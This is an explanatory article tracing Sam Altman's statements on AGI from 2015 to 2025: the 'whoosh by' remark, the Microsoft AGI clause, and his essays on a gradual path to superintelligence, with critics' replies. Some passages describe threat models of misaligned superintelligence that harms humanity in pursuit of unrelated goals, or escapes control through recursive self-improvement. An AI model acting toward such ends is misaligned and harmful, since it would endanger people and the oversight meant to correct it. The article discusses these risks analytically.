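# Sam Altman's claim that AGI will "whoosh by" and matter less than expected

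## From warnings of catastrophe to "much less than we all think": Altman on AGI, 2015 to November 2024

In 2024 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, began saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would come sooner than most people think. He also said that it would change society surprisingly little at first.

Altman made the best-known version of the claim at the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2024, after moving toward it for most of that year. It was an odd claim for him to make, because his company, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was trying to build AGI, and he had told audiences for years that machines smarter than people might end human life.

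### What the words mean

AGI is AI about as capable as people across most work. OpenAI's 2018 charter has a higher bar, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is slow if it takes many years and fast if it takes months or a few years. People who expect a fast takeoff usually have in mind recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster.

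Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and institutions, usually takes much longer than invention. In a January 2024 interview that CNBC Africa carried, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, said he expected systems better than humans at nearly everything "pretty soon", but thought companies would then need "decades" to absorb them.

By November 2024, Altman roughly believed that AGI would come soon and change little, while superintelligence, some years later, would change nearly everything. These beliefs are consistent, but how plausible the first is depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI only has to match an average office worker at most tasks, AI may well get there early and without much disruption. The charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Under that definition, a forecast of little change depends heavily on AI being adopted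 slowly.

### The 2015 posts

Altman's bluntest warnings predate OpenAI. In 2015, while president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, he published *Machine intelligence, part 1* on his blog and called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that a machine pursuing some unrelated goal might wipe people out without malice, because most goals could make use of resources that people currently use. He compared this to people washing bacteria off their hands.

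In part 2, which a reader later copied to the forum LessWrong as *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, he asked governments to regulate AI. He wanted the US to create a new agency, companies to demonstrate their capabilities to regulators regularly and, past a certain point, development to happen only on computers cut off from any network. He saw a possible upside but did not think it was "the default case". That June he told a conference that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Although the remark sounds like a joke, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) also reports him saying that in President Obama's place he would commit perhaps $100 billion to safety research.

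Two remarks in part 1 contain much of Altman's later claim, but without the reassurance. After writing that progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical" as software began to improve itself, he added in brackets that the change could instead be so gradual that "we may barely perceive it happening". He also complained that people redefine machine intelligence whenever a program gets good at something, as they had with chess and the quiz show Jeopardy.

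### A point on a continuum

In February 2023 Altman gave the gradual view more prominence in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which set out OpenAI's strategy and described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". He preferred a gradual transition to a sudden one because it would give people and institutions time to see what was happening, adapt the economy and write rules. He also thought a slower takeoff was "easier to make safe".

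In 2023, many people at OpenAI believed that an early AGI followed by a slow takeoff would be safest. If AGI came early, there would be less spare computing power for a new system to use to leap ahead suddenly, and a slow takeoff would leave time to solve safety problems by trial and error. A year later, Altman was forecasting what had been a preference about safety, an early AGI without a sudden break.

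Altman still wrote in the essay that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential", and that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals diverge from people's, could do "grievous harm to the world". He thought that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. He expected even a transition that began slowly to go fast in its final stages.

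He also promised that OpenAI would change its plans for releasing models if, "at some point", the balance of benefit and harm shifted. The blogger Scott Alexander objected in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that the company was carrying on with normal AI company business and putting off good behaviour until some indefinite date. His objection is stronger if AGI is a point on a continuum, because a company that plans to change course at a threshold needs one that somebody can recognise.

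Three months later Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Senator Richard Blumenthal read him his 2015 sentence about humanity's greatest threat and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. According to a rush transcript of the hearing (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*), Altman answered the question about jobs calmly. He said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, was good at "tasks, not jobs", and that it would automate some jobs away entirely but better ones would follow. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry who was also testifying, pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that the field would "cause significant harm to the world".

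On 30 May 2023, two weeks after the hearing, he signed the one-sentence statement in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

In 2023 Altman was already a gradualist and not very worried about jobs. He mostly feared systems well beyond the first AGI. The 2024 claim is therefore a partial reversal at most, though someone who knew only the extinction statement could understandably see it as a complete one.

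### Davos, January 2024

Altman's emphasis changed at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he said at a Bloomberg event that AGI could arrive in the "reasonably close-ish future" but would change the world and jobs "much less than we all think". VentureBeat reported that, in a conversation with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, he predicted that people would "freak out for two weeks" over AGI and then go back to human things. He expected a "surprisingly continuous" process in which each year's model was much better than the last. He also doubted that anybody still agreed on what AGI meant.

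He gave some reasons on a panel that week, and the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2024* (2024) quotes him more fully. When IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, commentators predicted the end of chess. The game has since become more popular than ever, Altman said, and almost nobody watches two machines play. He thought people would stay interested in people, and that most jobs would become more like his own, with more of the time spent deciding what to do.

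The chess example is weak evidence. People watch chess to see humans compete, so players don't lose their audience to a stronger machine, but people who want a contract checked or an invoice processed mostly don't care whether a human does it.

Altman wasn't always calm that month either. When the panel's moderator, Fareed Zakaria, asked what humans would still do best, he conceded that "it does feel different this time". *ChatGPT's creator Sam Altman was asked what humans would still do better* (Hetzner, 2024) also quotes him as saying that each step towards very powerful AI gives everybody "+10 crazy points". Days earlier he had told Bill Gates that AI would be the fastest technological revolution "by far" and that he worried about how quickly society would have to adapt, according to Slashdot's *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'*.

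There are several plausible motives for Altman's softer tone, but the evidence for them is mostly timing. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's board had fired Altman two months before and rehired him within days, and that most of the directors, whom it described as focused on AGI's dangers, had since left. CNBC Africa dated the change to when governments became interested in regulating the company. The term "AGI" also mattered commercially, because OpenAI's terms with Microsoft covered only technology that fell short of it. Altman had already taken a gradualist view in his 2023 essay, so he probably didn't invent it for the occasion. But his most quoted Davos lines left out the essay's other half, about extraordinary risks further along.

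### Stanford: no change in GDP, and subtle dangers

Altman gave a more careful version to students at Stanford that spring, in *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), a talk that Stanford eCorner posted on 1 May. The interviewer reminded him that he had once defined AGI as software with the competence of a median human, and Altman called that definition "too loose". He said people who ask about AGI really want to know when the world will be very different, and that this date might be far from the date when AGI is technically reached.

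He could imagine AI with PhD-level ability in any field, perhaps doing some research by itself, followed by years of "no change in global GDP growth". He found this strange and said it was "not my original intuition", which is the closest he came in these months to admitting that he had changed his mind. Unlike his Davos remarks, this version of the claim can be tested against economic statistics.

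Altman said 2030 might be "not that different" in some important ways. People would have a tool smarter than humans in many subjects, he said, and students would still come to hear about start-ups.

Asked about dangers, Altman said he worried more about subtle ones than cataclysms, because people already know to look out for those. He expected AI to change things less than people think in the short term and more in the long term, and he was unsure whether society could work out a new social contract in the time available. When a student then asked about geopolitics, Altman replied that AGI might change the global balance of power more than any other technology, even if daily life stayed much the same. That answer is hard to reconcile with his Davos remark about the world unless he meant ordinary life by "the world".

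### "A few thousand days"

In *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September 2024, Altman (2024) argued that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, had worked, that it improved predictably with scale, and that people would put more resources into it. He concluded that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days (!)", though it might take longer. He expected shared prosperity to follow if society made computing power cheap and spread the benefits widely. His examples of future triumphs included fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics.

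The natural reading of "a few thousand" days is 2,000 to 3,000, which, counted from the day of publication, would end between the middle of March 2030 and 10 December 2032. Futurism observed that a dictionary allows "a few" to mean as many as eight, and 8,000 days would run to August 2046. Altman gave no probability for any date, so his statement would be hard to prove wrong for a long time. TechSpot noted that OpenAI was trying to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion when he wrote it.

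The early end of the forecast's range fits poorly with the Stanford talk, because it puts superintelligence in the same year that Altman had pictured as not so different from 2024. Both could be right if superintelligence comes closer to the end of 2032, or if its effects also take years to show. Either way, he expected modest effects from AGI and much larger ones from superintelligence. If the two are only a few years apart, "at first little will change" describes a short period.

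### Where "whoosh" comes from

Altman used the word "whoosh" in October 2024 at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, when talking about Alan Turing's test. A machine passes the test if a person conversing with it can't tell it from a human.

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, had asked how close AGI was. Altman answered that the company was trying to stop using the term and had replaced it with five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. Fortune (2024) had described the scale in July, when executives told staff that the company was at level one. Altman now put OpenAI at level two because of o1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers.

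Altman expected AGI to be "very blurry", part of a "smooth exponential", and thought historians would never agree on a date for it. He said that AI had passed even the Turing test, which he had once thought a clear milestone, during a fuzzy period and "no one cared". The transcript published by the podcast Latent Space, made from poor audio, says the test went "oosh and bye", but Altman almost certainly said that it "went whooshing by".

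He made one exception, saying that an AI system better at AI research than the whole of OpenAI would feel to him like "some sort of important discontinuity". He then partly withdrew this, saying that progress would probably still follow a smooth curve. But he had made the same exception in the 2015 post, where progress goes vertical, and in the 2023 essay, where the final stages are fast. From 2015 to 2024, the sudden change he allowed for was always recursive self-improvement, so his 2024 reassurances are best read as covering the period before it.

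At the same session he predicted that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, would change "the way the world works" in a short time. He said people would soon get used to having a month's work done in an hour, and by 2030 would think of it as what a human is supposed to be able to do. This differs from his Stanford claim, in which powerful AI left no trace in the growth figures for years, because here the change is large and people stop noticing it. Altman moved between the two claims without marking the difference, and only the Stanford one can be tested against growth figures.

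20VC's *Sam Altman* (2024), a podcast interview with the investor Harry Stebbings, followed on 4 November. Asked about the next five years, Altman imagined people remarking that "the AGI moment came and went" amid a "totally crazy" pace of progress, while society changed "surprisingly little". He was vaguer about when AGI would arrive. The interview implies about 2029, yet later that month Robb (2024), in *Sam Altman AGI Prediction Boldly Claims Machines Will Think Like Us*, reported from a recent interview that Altman expected it within a year.

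Windows Central applied the phrase to AGI in its headline, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'*. The article itself uses the verb only for the Turing test, and outside quotation marks. Recall's *Sam Altman* (2024), a machine-generated summary with time stamps, places the five-year forecast at 37:26 and the Turing test at 38:11, so the headline combined two remarks that Altman made 45 seconds apart.

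That was fair to him, since he offered the test as an example of how he expected AGI to go, but it hides the weakest step in his reasoning. The Turing test measures whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, and hardly anyone's wages depended on the result. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the paid work it can do better than people, so public indifference to the Turing test is weak evidence about what AGI will do.

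## The DealBook statement of December 2024 and the Microsoft contract behind it

Altman made the best-known version of the claim on 4 December 2024, a month after the podcast with Stebbings. The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin was interviewing him before an audience at Jazz at Lincoln Center in New York, and The New York Times released the conversation as *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society*. They had been discussing Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, and had turned to what would happen to the two companies' contract if OpenAI built AGI.

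### The exchange with Sorkin

Altman began with ChatGPT's growth to 300 million weekly users, who sent it a billion messages a day, two years after its release, according to the Marketing AI Institute. He repeated his September forecast of superintelligence, and said that agents would matter in 2025 and that progress wasn't stalling. Sorkin later brought up reports that the $13 billion Microsoft deal was falling apart. Altman replied, "I don't think we're disentangling," but admitted to some "misalignments or challenges", Keegan reports in *Sam Altman denies OpenAI's Microsoft deal is falling apart, teases product launches*.

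Video Highlight's *The Next Frontier*, a machine-made summary of the recording, places Altman's AGI prediction directly after a discussion of what AGI would mean for the Microsoft deal. This order bears on the later argument about his motives. Windows Central's *The safety concerns expressed actually don't come at the AGI moment* reports that he said OpenAI intended to treat AGI as a marker along the way and had "left ourselves some flexibility because we don't know what will happen". He went on to his guess about AGI in the same sentence. Given the subject, "flexibility" probably meant room in the contract.

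Alex Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* (The Verge, 2024) quotes Altman's guess that OpenAI would "hit AGI sooner than most people in the world think" and that "it will matter much less". Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* transcribes the quote slightly differently but has the same ending. Windows Central printed "it won't matter much less", which reverses the meaning. In its own summary of the interview, Windows Central wrote that Altman expected "surprisingly little" effect on society, so the "won't" is a mistake.

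Altman then said that the world would go on mostly as before, except that "things grow faster". In Beebom's transcription, he also said that the economy "moves faster". At Stanford that spring, he had imagined years of very capable AI with no change in growth. By December he had a less strange forecast, in which growth would pick up while the rest of life stayed roughly the same.

Altman thought the economy would be disrupted later than most people assume because of "inertia in society". He said that perhaps little would happen for a couple of years, and "then maybe a lot changes". According to Video Highlight, he added that these changes could be more intense than people anticipate, though he was confident that people would find new jobs.

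Altman thought that researchers would solve the technical safety problems, but that even a technically safe superintelligence would need global coordination and new policy. He defended OpenAI's practice of releasing systems step by step so that society could adjust to them. In *OpenAI's Altman*, McKay quotes him as saying, "We need to start while the stakes are lower."

### Four claims and what they rest on

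The answer contains four separate claims:

1. AGI will arrive sooner than most people expect.
2. Not much will change in the first couple of years, because society has inertia, and then a lot may change.
3. Many of the safety concerns that people attach to AGI don't come "at the AGI moment".
4. There will be "a long continuation" between AGI and superintelligence.

The reassurance about safety depends on a long period between AGI and superintelligence. If superintelligence arrived six months after AGI, the danger would be delayed by only six months. Altman didn't say how long the period would be, but his other forecasts limit it. His September essay pointed to superintelligence between early 2030 and late 2032. Heath notes that Altman had recently hinted at AGI as soon as 2025, which would leave a gap of four to eight years. If AGI came in 2029, as the Stebbings interview implied, the gap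 could be from a few months to four years.

If the date of superintelligence is fixed, an earlier date for AGI makes the continuation between them longer and the reassurance stronger. One way to get an earlier date is to use a less demanding definition of AGI.

The quiet first years that Altman predicted after AGI also depend on a gap before superintelligence, which he expected to change nearly everything, and on AGI not shortening that gap. But AI research is economically valuable work, and a system that meets the charter's definition might well be better at it than people are. At DevDay, Altman had said that only AI that outdid OpenAI's researchers would feel like a break. In *AI #94*, a weekly survey published that December, Mowshowitz (2024), a blogger who writes about AI risk, discussed the economist Anton Korinek's projections of what AGI would do to wages. In Korinek's scenarios, wages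 do well at first and then fall below their baseline. Mowshowitz welcomed the attempt but thought its biggest flaw was ignoring the risks of human extinction or loss of control and the chance that AGI leads rapidly to superintelligence, a criticism that also applies to Altman's quiet interval.

Even a long continuation wouldn't postpone every danger. In a Bloomberg interview published a month later, Altman said he still expected serious, or potentially serious, short-term problems with cybersecurity and biology. These problems could arise without superintelligence. This is consistent with what he told Sorkin, because he had said only "a lot of" the safety concerns, but he left a large exception unstated.

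Safety researchers had reasons to doubt the rest of it too. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, left the company earlier in 2024 warning that "building smarter-than-human machines is an inherently dangerous endeavor", which would include building the first such machines. In January 2025, Mowshowitz discussed the approach behind Altman's answer in *OpenAI #10*, a reply to the Bloomberg interview and a new essay by Altman. He guessed that gradual release had on balance been good for safety so far, but he didn't believe that anybody could align superintelligent systems "primarily by reacting to problems you observe in present systems". He also inferred from OpenAI's plans that the company expected superintelligence shortly after AGI. If he was right on either point, the years after AGI would be less useful for making superintelligence safe than Altman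 implied.

Inertia is the part of Altman's answer with the best independent support. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor later argued at length that advanced AI will diffuse slowly even once it exists. But *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes them as regarding superintelligence as something between meaningless and impossible. The group itself takes superintelligence seriously and rejects slow diffusion. Altman's view requires slow diffusion for the first few years and superintelligence afterward. The two can go together, but someone who holds both has to explain why inertia would restrain AGI at first but not later.

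ChatGPT's growth is weak evidence for or against Altman's claim, which was about economic disruption. It reached three hundred million weekly users in two years, which is very fast for any technology and shows that people will take up AI quickly if all they need is a browser. But economic disruption usually requires firms to reorganise work.

### Is it still AGI?

Heath's headline was that Altman had lowered the bar for AGI. He wrote that OpenAI had once expected AGI to "automate the great majority of intellectual labor", and that its leaders now seemed to use "superintelligence" for what they used to call AGI. He had also heard that OpenAI intended to combine its language models and declare the result to be AGI. If so, AGI would come sooner and matter less, as Altman forecast, because the word now meant something easier to achieve and less important.

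Within days, OpenAI employee Vahid Kazemi wrote that the company had "already achieved AGI", by which he meant a system better than most humans at most tasks. By that standard, Altman's prediction was already coming true when he made it, because AGI existed and the world was mostly unchanged. Mowshowitz, who quotes Kazemi in *AI #94*, rejected this use of the term. He wrote that people should care about AGI that transforms things in a way earlier AI didn't, and that nobody had built that yet. By his definition, a system that mattered much less than expected would hardly count as AGI.

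In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in the Senate in 2023, distinguishes people who move their goalposts from people who avoid putting any up. He faults an essay of Altman's for discussing AGI's implications without defining it. The DealBook answer, as the press quoted it, doesn't define AGI either. It compares AGI with what most people expect of it. Marcus also didn't accept that AGI was close. In January 2025, after Altman had written that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and then played down the resulting excitement, Marcus's *Breaking news* repeated his prediction that AGI would not arrive that year.

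OpenAI's own record partly supports Heath's claim that superintelligence has taken over AGI's old meaning. In 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* said, in a passage that Beebom quotes, that AGI would come with "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". At DealBook, Altman moved many of the dangers, and most of the disruption, to some time after AGI. But the 2023 essay had already separated AGI from superintelligence and attached the gravest harm to superintelligence.

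*Artificial General Intelligence*, by The Enlightened Spectator, sets out a charitable reading of Altman's wording beside a hostile one. On the charitable reading, OpenAI wrote its 2018 definition before it knew what it was building, and fields that learn quickly revise their terms. It would be a double standard to demand more precision from OpenAI than AI researchers in general have achieved. Altman also spoke of "what we call AGI" and "what we call superintelligence", which at least presents them as labels. Even before December 2024, his median-human definition of AGI set a lower bar than the charter's.

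The better defence is that the claim is still substantive under the charter's definition of AGI. Even if a system outperformed people at most paid work, employers would need to find out what it can do, decide who is liable for its mistakes and rearrange jobs around it, and two years isn't long for that. This is a bold forecast and could easily be wrong, but it isn't true merely by definition. Heath's objection defeats the claim only if Altman meant a less demanding definition, and he left both readings open.

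### The AGI clause, 2019 to 2026

Heath called the timing convenient because OpenAI's deal with Microsoft had "what amounts to an escape hatch" tied to AGI, not superintelligence.

The AGI exclusion dated from 2019, when OpenAI set up a profit-making subsidiary and took its first investment from Microsoft. Microsoft got rights to use and sell OpenAI's technology, except for AGI. OpenAI's website said that AGI was "explicitly carved out of all commercial and IP licensing agreements", and the board of the OpenAI nonprofit had the power to decide when the company had reached it. The official purpose was to keep the most powerful technology out of purely commercial hands. Microsoft went on to invest at least $13 billion under these terms.

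OpenAI could thus end much of what Microsoft had paid for. Whoever controlled OpenAI's board held that power, so, as the Enlightened Spectator points out, Altman's five-day removal in November 2023 mattered more to Microsoft than an ordinary boardroom fight would have. Beebom, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI executives saw the clause as leverage for ending the deal or getting a better one.

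In December 2024, days after the DealBook interview, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering dropping the clause to attract more investment. The clause gave Microsoft little reason to pay for systems that it would lose once they were complete. Mowshowitz was scathing about the idea in *AI #94*, where he described the clause as a protection against commercial misuse of powerful technology. He asked what Microsoft was offering in return for dropping it, given that most of OpenAI's value would come after AGI.

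On 26 December, *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of 'AGI'* (Maxwell, 2024) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site. According to leaked documents, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have reached AGI once it had a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Neither company had published the agreement. If the report is accurate, the board had much less freedom to declare AGI than the 2019 terms suggest. OpenAI was losing money at the time, and a bundle of existing language models would have been far below the threshold. The definition still left some room for dispute, because a system could be capable of generating such profits before it had done so.

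In October 2025 the companies restructured their partnership, and OpenAI could no longer declare AGI without confirmation from a panel of independent experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* criticized the companies for publishing no definition of AGI, no criteria for the panel and no names of its members. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, a commentary from the same week, called outside experts a sensible idea but questioned who would choose them. Altman meanwhile said on a livestream that the term had become "hugely overloaded".

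On 27 April 2026 the companies removed the clause. Microsoft's licence now runs to 2032 whatever anybody declares.

### Did Altman lower the bar to get out of the contract?

The suspicion is reasonable. In December 2024 OpenAI stood to gain from an early AGI, and its executives reportedly saw the clause as leverage. While discussing that contract, its chief executive told an audience that AGI was coming sooner than people thought. Playing down the effects would also help OpenAI, since it is easier to declare AGI if nobody expects the world to change immediately.

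OpenAI's actions, though, fit badly with the idea that the remark was part of a plan to escape the contract. The company never invoked the clause. Within days of the interview it was reportedly prepared to give the clause up, and it later accepted a panel that could overrule its decision. If the $100 billion threshold was real, nothing Altman told Sorkin could have brought a declaration closer, whatever the public took "AGI" to mean. Altman had also made much the same claim at Davos eleven months earlier. He made it again in December 2025, when OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether AGI had been reached. The clause no longer existed by the time the company announced an "AGI era" in September 2026.

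The charge that the statement was a bargaining move is harder to dismiss. Microsoft would pay more to remove the clause if AGI seemed near, so if OpenAI meant to sell its right, it had a reason to make AGI seem near. OpenAI's willingness to drop the clause is evidence that it wasn't trying to escape the contract, but hardly any evidence that it wasn't bargaining, since a company using the clause as leverage would also be willing to give it up. The profit threshold counts against both explanations, because a threat that OpenAI couldn't carry out for years wouldn't have frightened Microsoft much. Altman's persistence after 2025 is only moderate evidence of sincerity, because people tend to stick to a position they have taken in public, whatever first led them to it.

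Altman could also have had motives unrelated to Microsoft. Beebom suggested Elon Musk's lawsuit as one. The suit argued that OpenAI's control of AGI without adequate safeguards could end in catastrophe, an accusation that would be weaker if AGI changed little. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, suggested another motive in 2025, after Altman had called AGI "not a super-useful term". According to the Enlightened Spectator, Tegmark saw this as a way to avoid regulation while continuing to build more powerful models. The same motive could also apply to the DealBook remarks, since governments have less reason to regulate AGI if the danger comes later. But Altman also told Sorkin that superintelligence would require global coordination, which would be an odd thing to bring up if he wanted to keep governments away.

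Altman may also have believed what he said. He had held most of the view since at least early 2023, and two years of watching people get used to ChatGPT could have persuaded him of the rest. The claim could have been both sincere and useful to OpenAI, and no public evidence settles his motive. Private messages from the negotiations might show whether anyone at OpenAI connected his public definitions of AGI with the contract. Without them, the charge that he was trying to escape the contract looks weak, and the charge that he was seeking bargaining power is unproven. Neither charge bears on whether AGI would arrive early and change little.

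## The essays and interviews of 2025: a gradual road to superintelligence

At DealBook, Altman gave little argument for his forecast. He made the argument in 2025, in three blog essays and several interviews, and by December he was describing AGI's quiet arrival in the past tense.

### January: "Reflections" and the Bloomberg interview

Most of Altman's *Reflections* (2025), posted in early January, is about ChatGPT's growth and his firing and return. Near the end, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". He thought the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and noticeably change what companies produce. OpenAI was already beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence.

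He didn't say which traditional understanding he meant. TIME pointed to the charter's definition, and added that an AGI could manage a complex coding project from start to finish. In a Bloomberg interview published the same weekend, Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term". The payments news site PYMNTS quotes him as saying that some people would apply the term to each of OpenAI's five levels. The levels range from chatbots, which the world had already adjusted to, to AI that can do an organisation's work, which would almost certainly have a visible effect on the economy.

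Altman also told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's coming presidential term, which ends in January 2029. He admitted that his earlier date of 2025 had been "totally random". In a column that NDTV carried, Parmy Olson found his candour refreshing until he immediately made another prediction. Two weeks later, amid rumours that OpenAI had already built AGI, he told his followers to cut their expectations a hundredfold, Fortune reported.

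Gary Marcus answered within a day in *Sam Altman thinks that AGI is basically a solved problem*. He argued that language models still invented facts and struggled with problems unlike their training data. OpenAI's o1 did 30% worse on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, after small changes such as new variable names. By November, OpenAI had systems that outperformed the smartest people in some of the hardest intellectual competitions, so the mathematics example was soon out of date. Marcus was disputing when AGI would come, which leaves open how much it would matter.

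### February: three regularities

In *Three Observations*, published on 9 February, Altman wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view". Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming* that many academic researchers regarded such claims as marketing spin. Altman now loosely defined AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields", a lower bar than the charter's. In a footnote, he said he did not intend to reinterpret the contract with Microsoft.

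The essay rests on three claims about the economics of AI:

1. A model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
3. The social and economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

Suppose each step of intelligence takes ten times the resources of the last. If the value of AI also rose tenfold with each step, it would only keep pace with the cost. If value grows faster than exponentially, the multiplier itself rises with each step. Altman gives no figures, so the table uses invented multipliers of 10, 20 and 40.

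| Steps added | Resources | Value | Value per unit of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 |

By these numbers, the third step is by far the most expensive but also the best investment. This is why Altman saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon.

Ten days later, Marcus objected in Fortune that the scaling laws behind the first claim are observations that, unlike gravity, might not hold forever. That objection is fair, but the third claim has much less support. Altman offers no data for it and no unit for either intelligence or value. It is probably true of only some kinds of work. Once a system processes invoices without mistakes, a more intelligent one adds little, but in drug discovery every gain in ability might add value.

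### Checking the price claim

To illustrate the second claim, Altman wrote that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. (A token is a word or part of a word, and developers pay by the token.) Andrew Ng's *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies* (2024) puts GPT-4 at $36 per million tokens in March 2023 and GPT-4o at $4 after a price cut 17 months later, assuming four input tokens for every output token. That is a ninefold fall, whereas a tenfold fall every year would have cut the price 26-fold over the same period.

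The figure of 150 fits a different model, the smaller GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI launched at 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. With Ng's weights that comes to 24 cents, exactly a 150th of GPT-4's price, so Altman probably had GPT-4o mini in mind. But his rule predicts a fall of only about 22-fold over the 16 months between the two launches. OpenAI also offered GPT-4o mini to ChatGPT users in place of GPT-3.5, so it is debatable whether it counts as the same level of AI as GPT-4.

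The rule is better supported than the example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and that the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year across performance milestones. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. It measures the cost of running whole benchmarks, which accounts for newer models using more tokens to reach an answer.

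They also found that the cost of running the best models was rising by 3 to 18 times a year. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, likewise found that prices fell steadily for cheap and mid-range models but showed almost no steady decline for flagships. The first AI to match people across most work may therefore be expensive, which would help to make its arrival less noticeable. That effect wouldn't last long, because at Altman's rate a job that costs $1,000 in the first year costs $10 two years later.

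### Can AGI be both valuable and quiet?

Altman wrote in *Three Observations* that "life will go on mostly the same in the short run," though he expected the long-term changes to be huge. This seems to conflict with his third claim, because if each step in intelligence is worth more than all the earlier ones together, as in the table, the step to human level should bring the largest change so far.

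Slow diffusion resolves part of the tension, because the table shows what AI would be worth if everybody used it well. If firms have fully absorbed the second step, worth 200, and AGI is the third, worth another 7,800, then using 1% of AGI's value in the first year gains them 78, and most people might notice little. At 10% the gain is 780, nearly four times what all earlier AI was worth. Slow diffusion can therefore keep people from noticing a jump of this size for a few years, but for it to go unnoticed for decades, firms would have to ignore AGI almost entirely.

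Altman compared AI to the transistor, which spread into almost every product without most people thinking about it. But he also asked readers to imagine a million software agents, each able to do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do on tasks of up to a couple of days. Such agents should spread faster than the transistor did, because firms already know how to hand work to a colleague, while engineers had to design transistors into each new product.

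The investment argument also limits how long the quiet period can last. Spending of $100 billion a year is about 0.1% of world output, and AI companies could earn that back without most people noticing. Two more tenfold increases would take it to about 10%. By then, either AI companies would be earning enormous sums and the economy would look quite different, or investors would have stopped funding further increases.

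### June: "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* on 10 June that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the edge of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return, and the singularity is the point at which technology improves too fast for anyone to foresee what follows. He thought superintelligence was close but found life "much less weird than it seems like it should be", noting that people still died of disease and robots weren't walking the streets.

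Altman gave dates for advances in AI, with less confidence about the later ones. He said that agents that do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, that systems that could work out novel insights would "likely" arrive in 2026, and that robots that could do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027.

Altman explained the calm by saying that people adapt quickly to each advance. They are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph and soon want to know when it will write a novel. He thought that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, but that the decade would probably also be "wildly different from any time that has come before", with abundant intelligence and energy. These predictions are compatible because the first concerns what people value and the second what they can do. But Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that people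 did all those things in 1000 BCE, so the first amounts to predicting that people will be alive in the 2030s.

Altman also described researchers' use of AI to build better AI as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". At DevDay he had said that recursive self-improvement might cause a sudden break. Now he described progress as "one smooth curve", while conceding that it would be "quite different" if AI could do a decade's research in a year or a month. Slow diffusion would offer little protection against such a jump, because the laboratory that builds the system can start using it the same day.

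Altman proposed solving the alignment problem first, so that AI reliably acts on what people "collectively really want over the long-term". The next step would be to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He didn't say how to solve alignment, or what should happen if superintelligence was ready before alignment was solved.

### Replies to the essay

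Mowshowitz thought this plan came down to "solve alignment" and then muddle through. He also saw a conflict in it, because AI systems that all act on humanity's collective wishes can't also give each user much freedom. He quotes two people who disagreed about Altman's framing of the problem. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, worried more that nobody would be able to align superintelligence with any goal, short-term or long-term. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI risk researcher, thought Altman had the right target but was "wildly optimistic" about hitting it.

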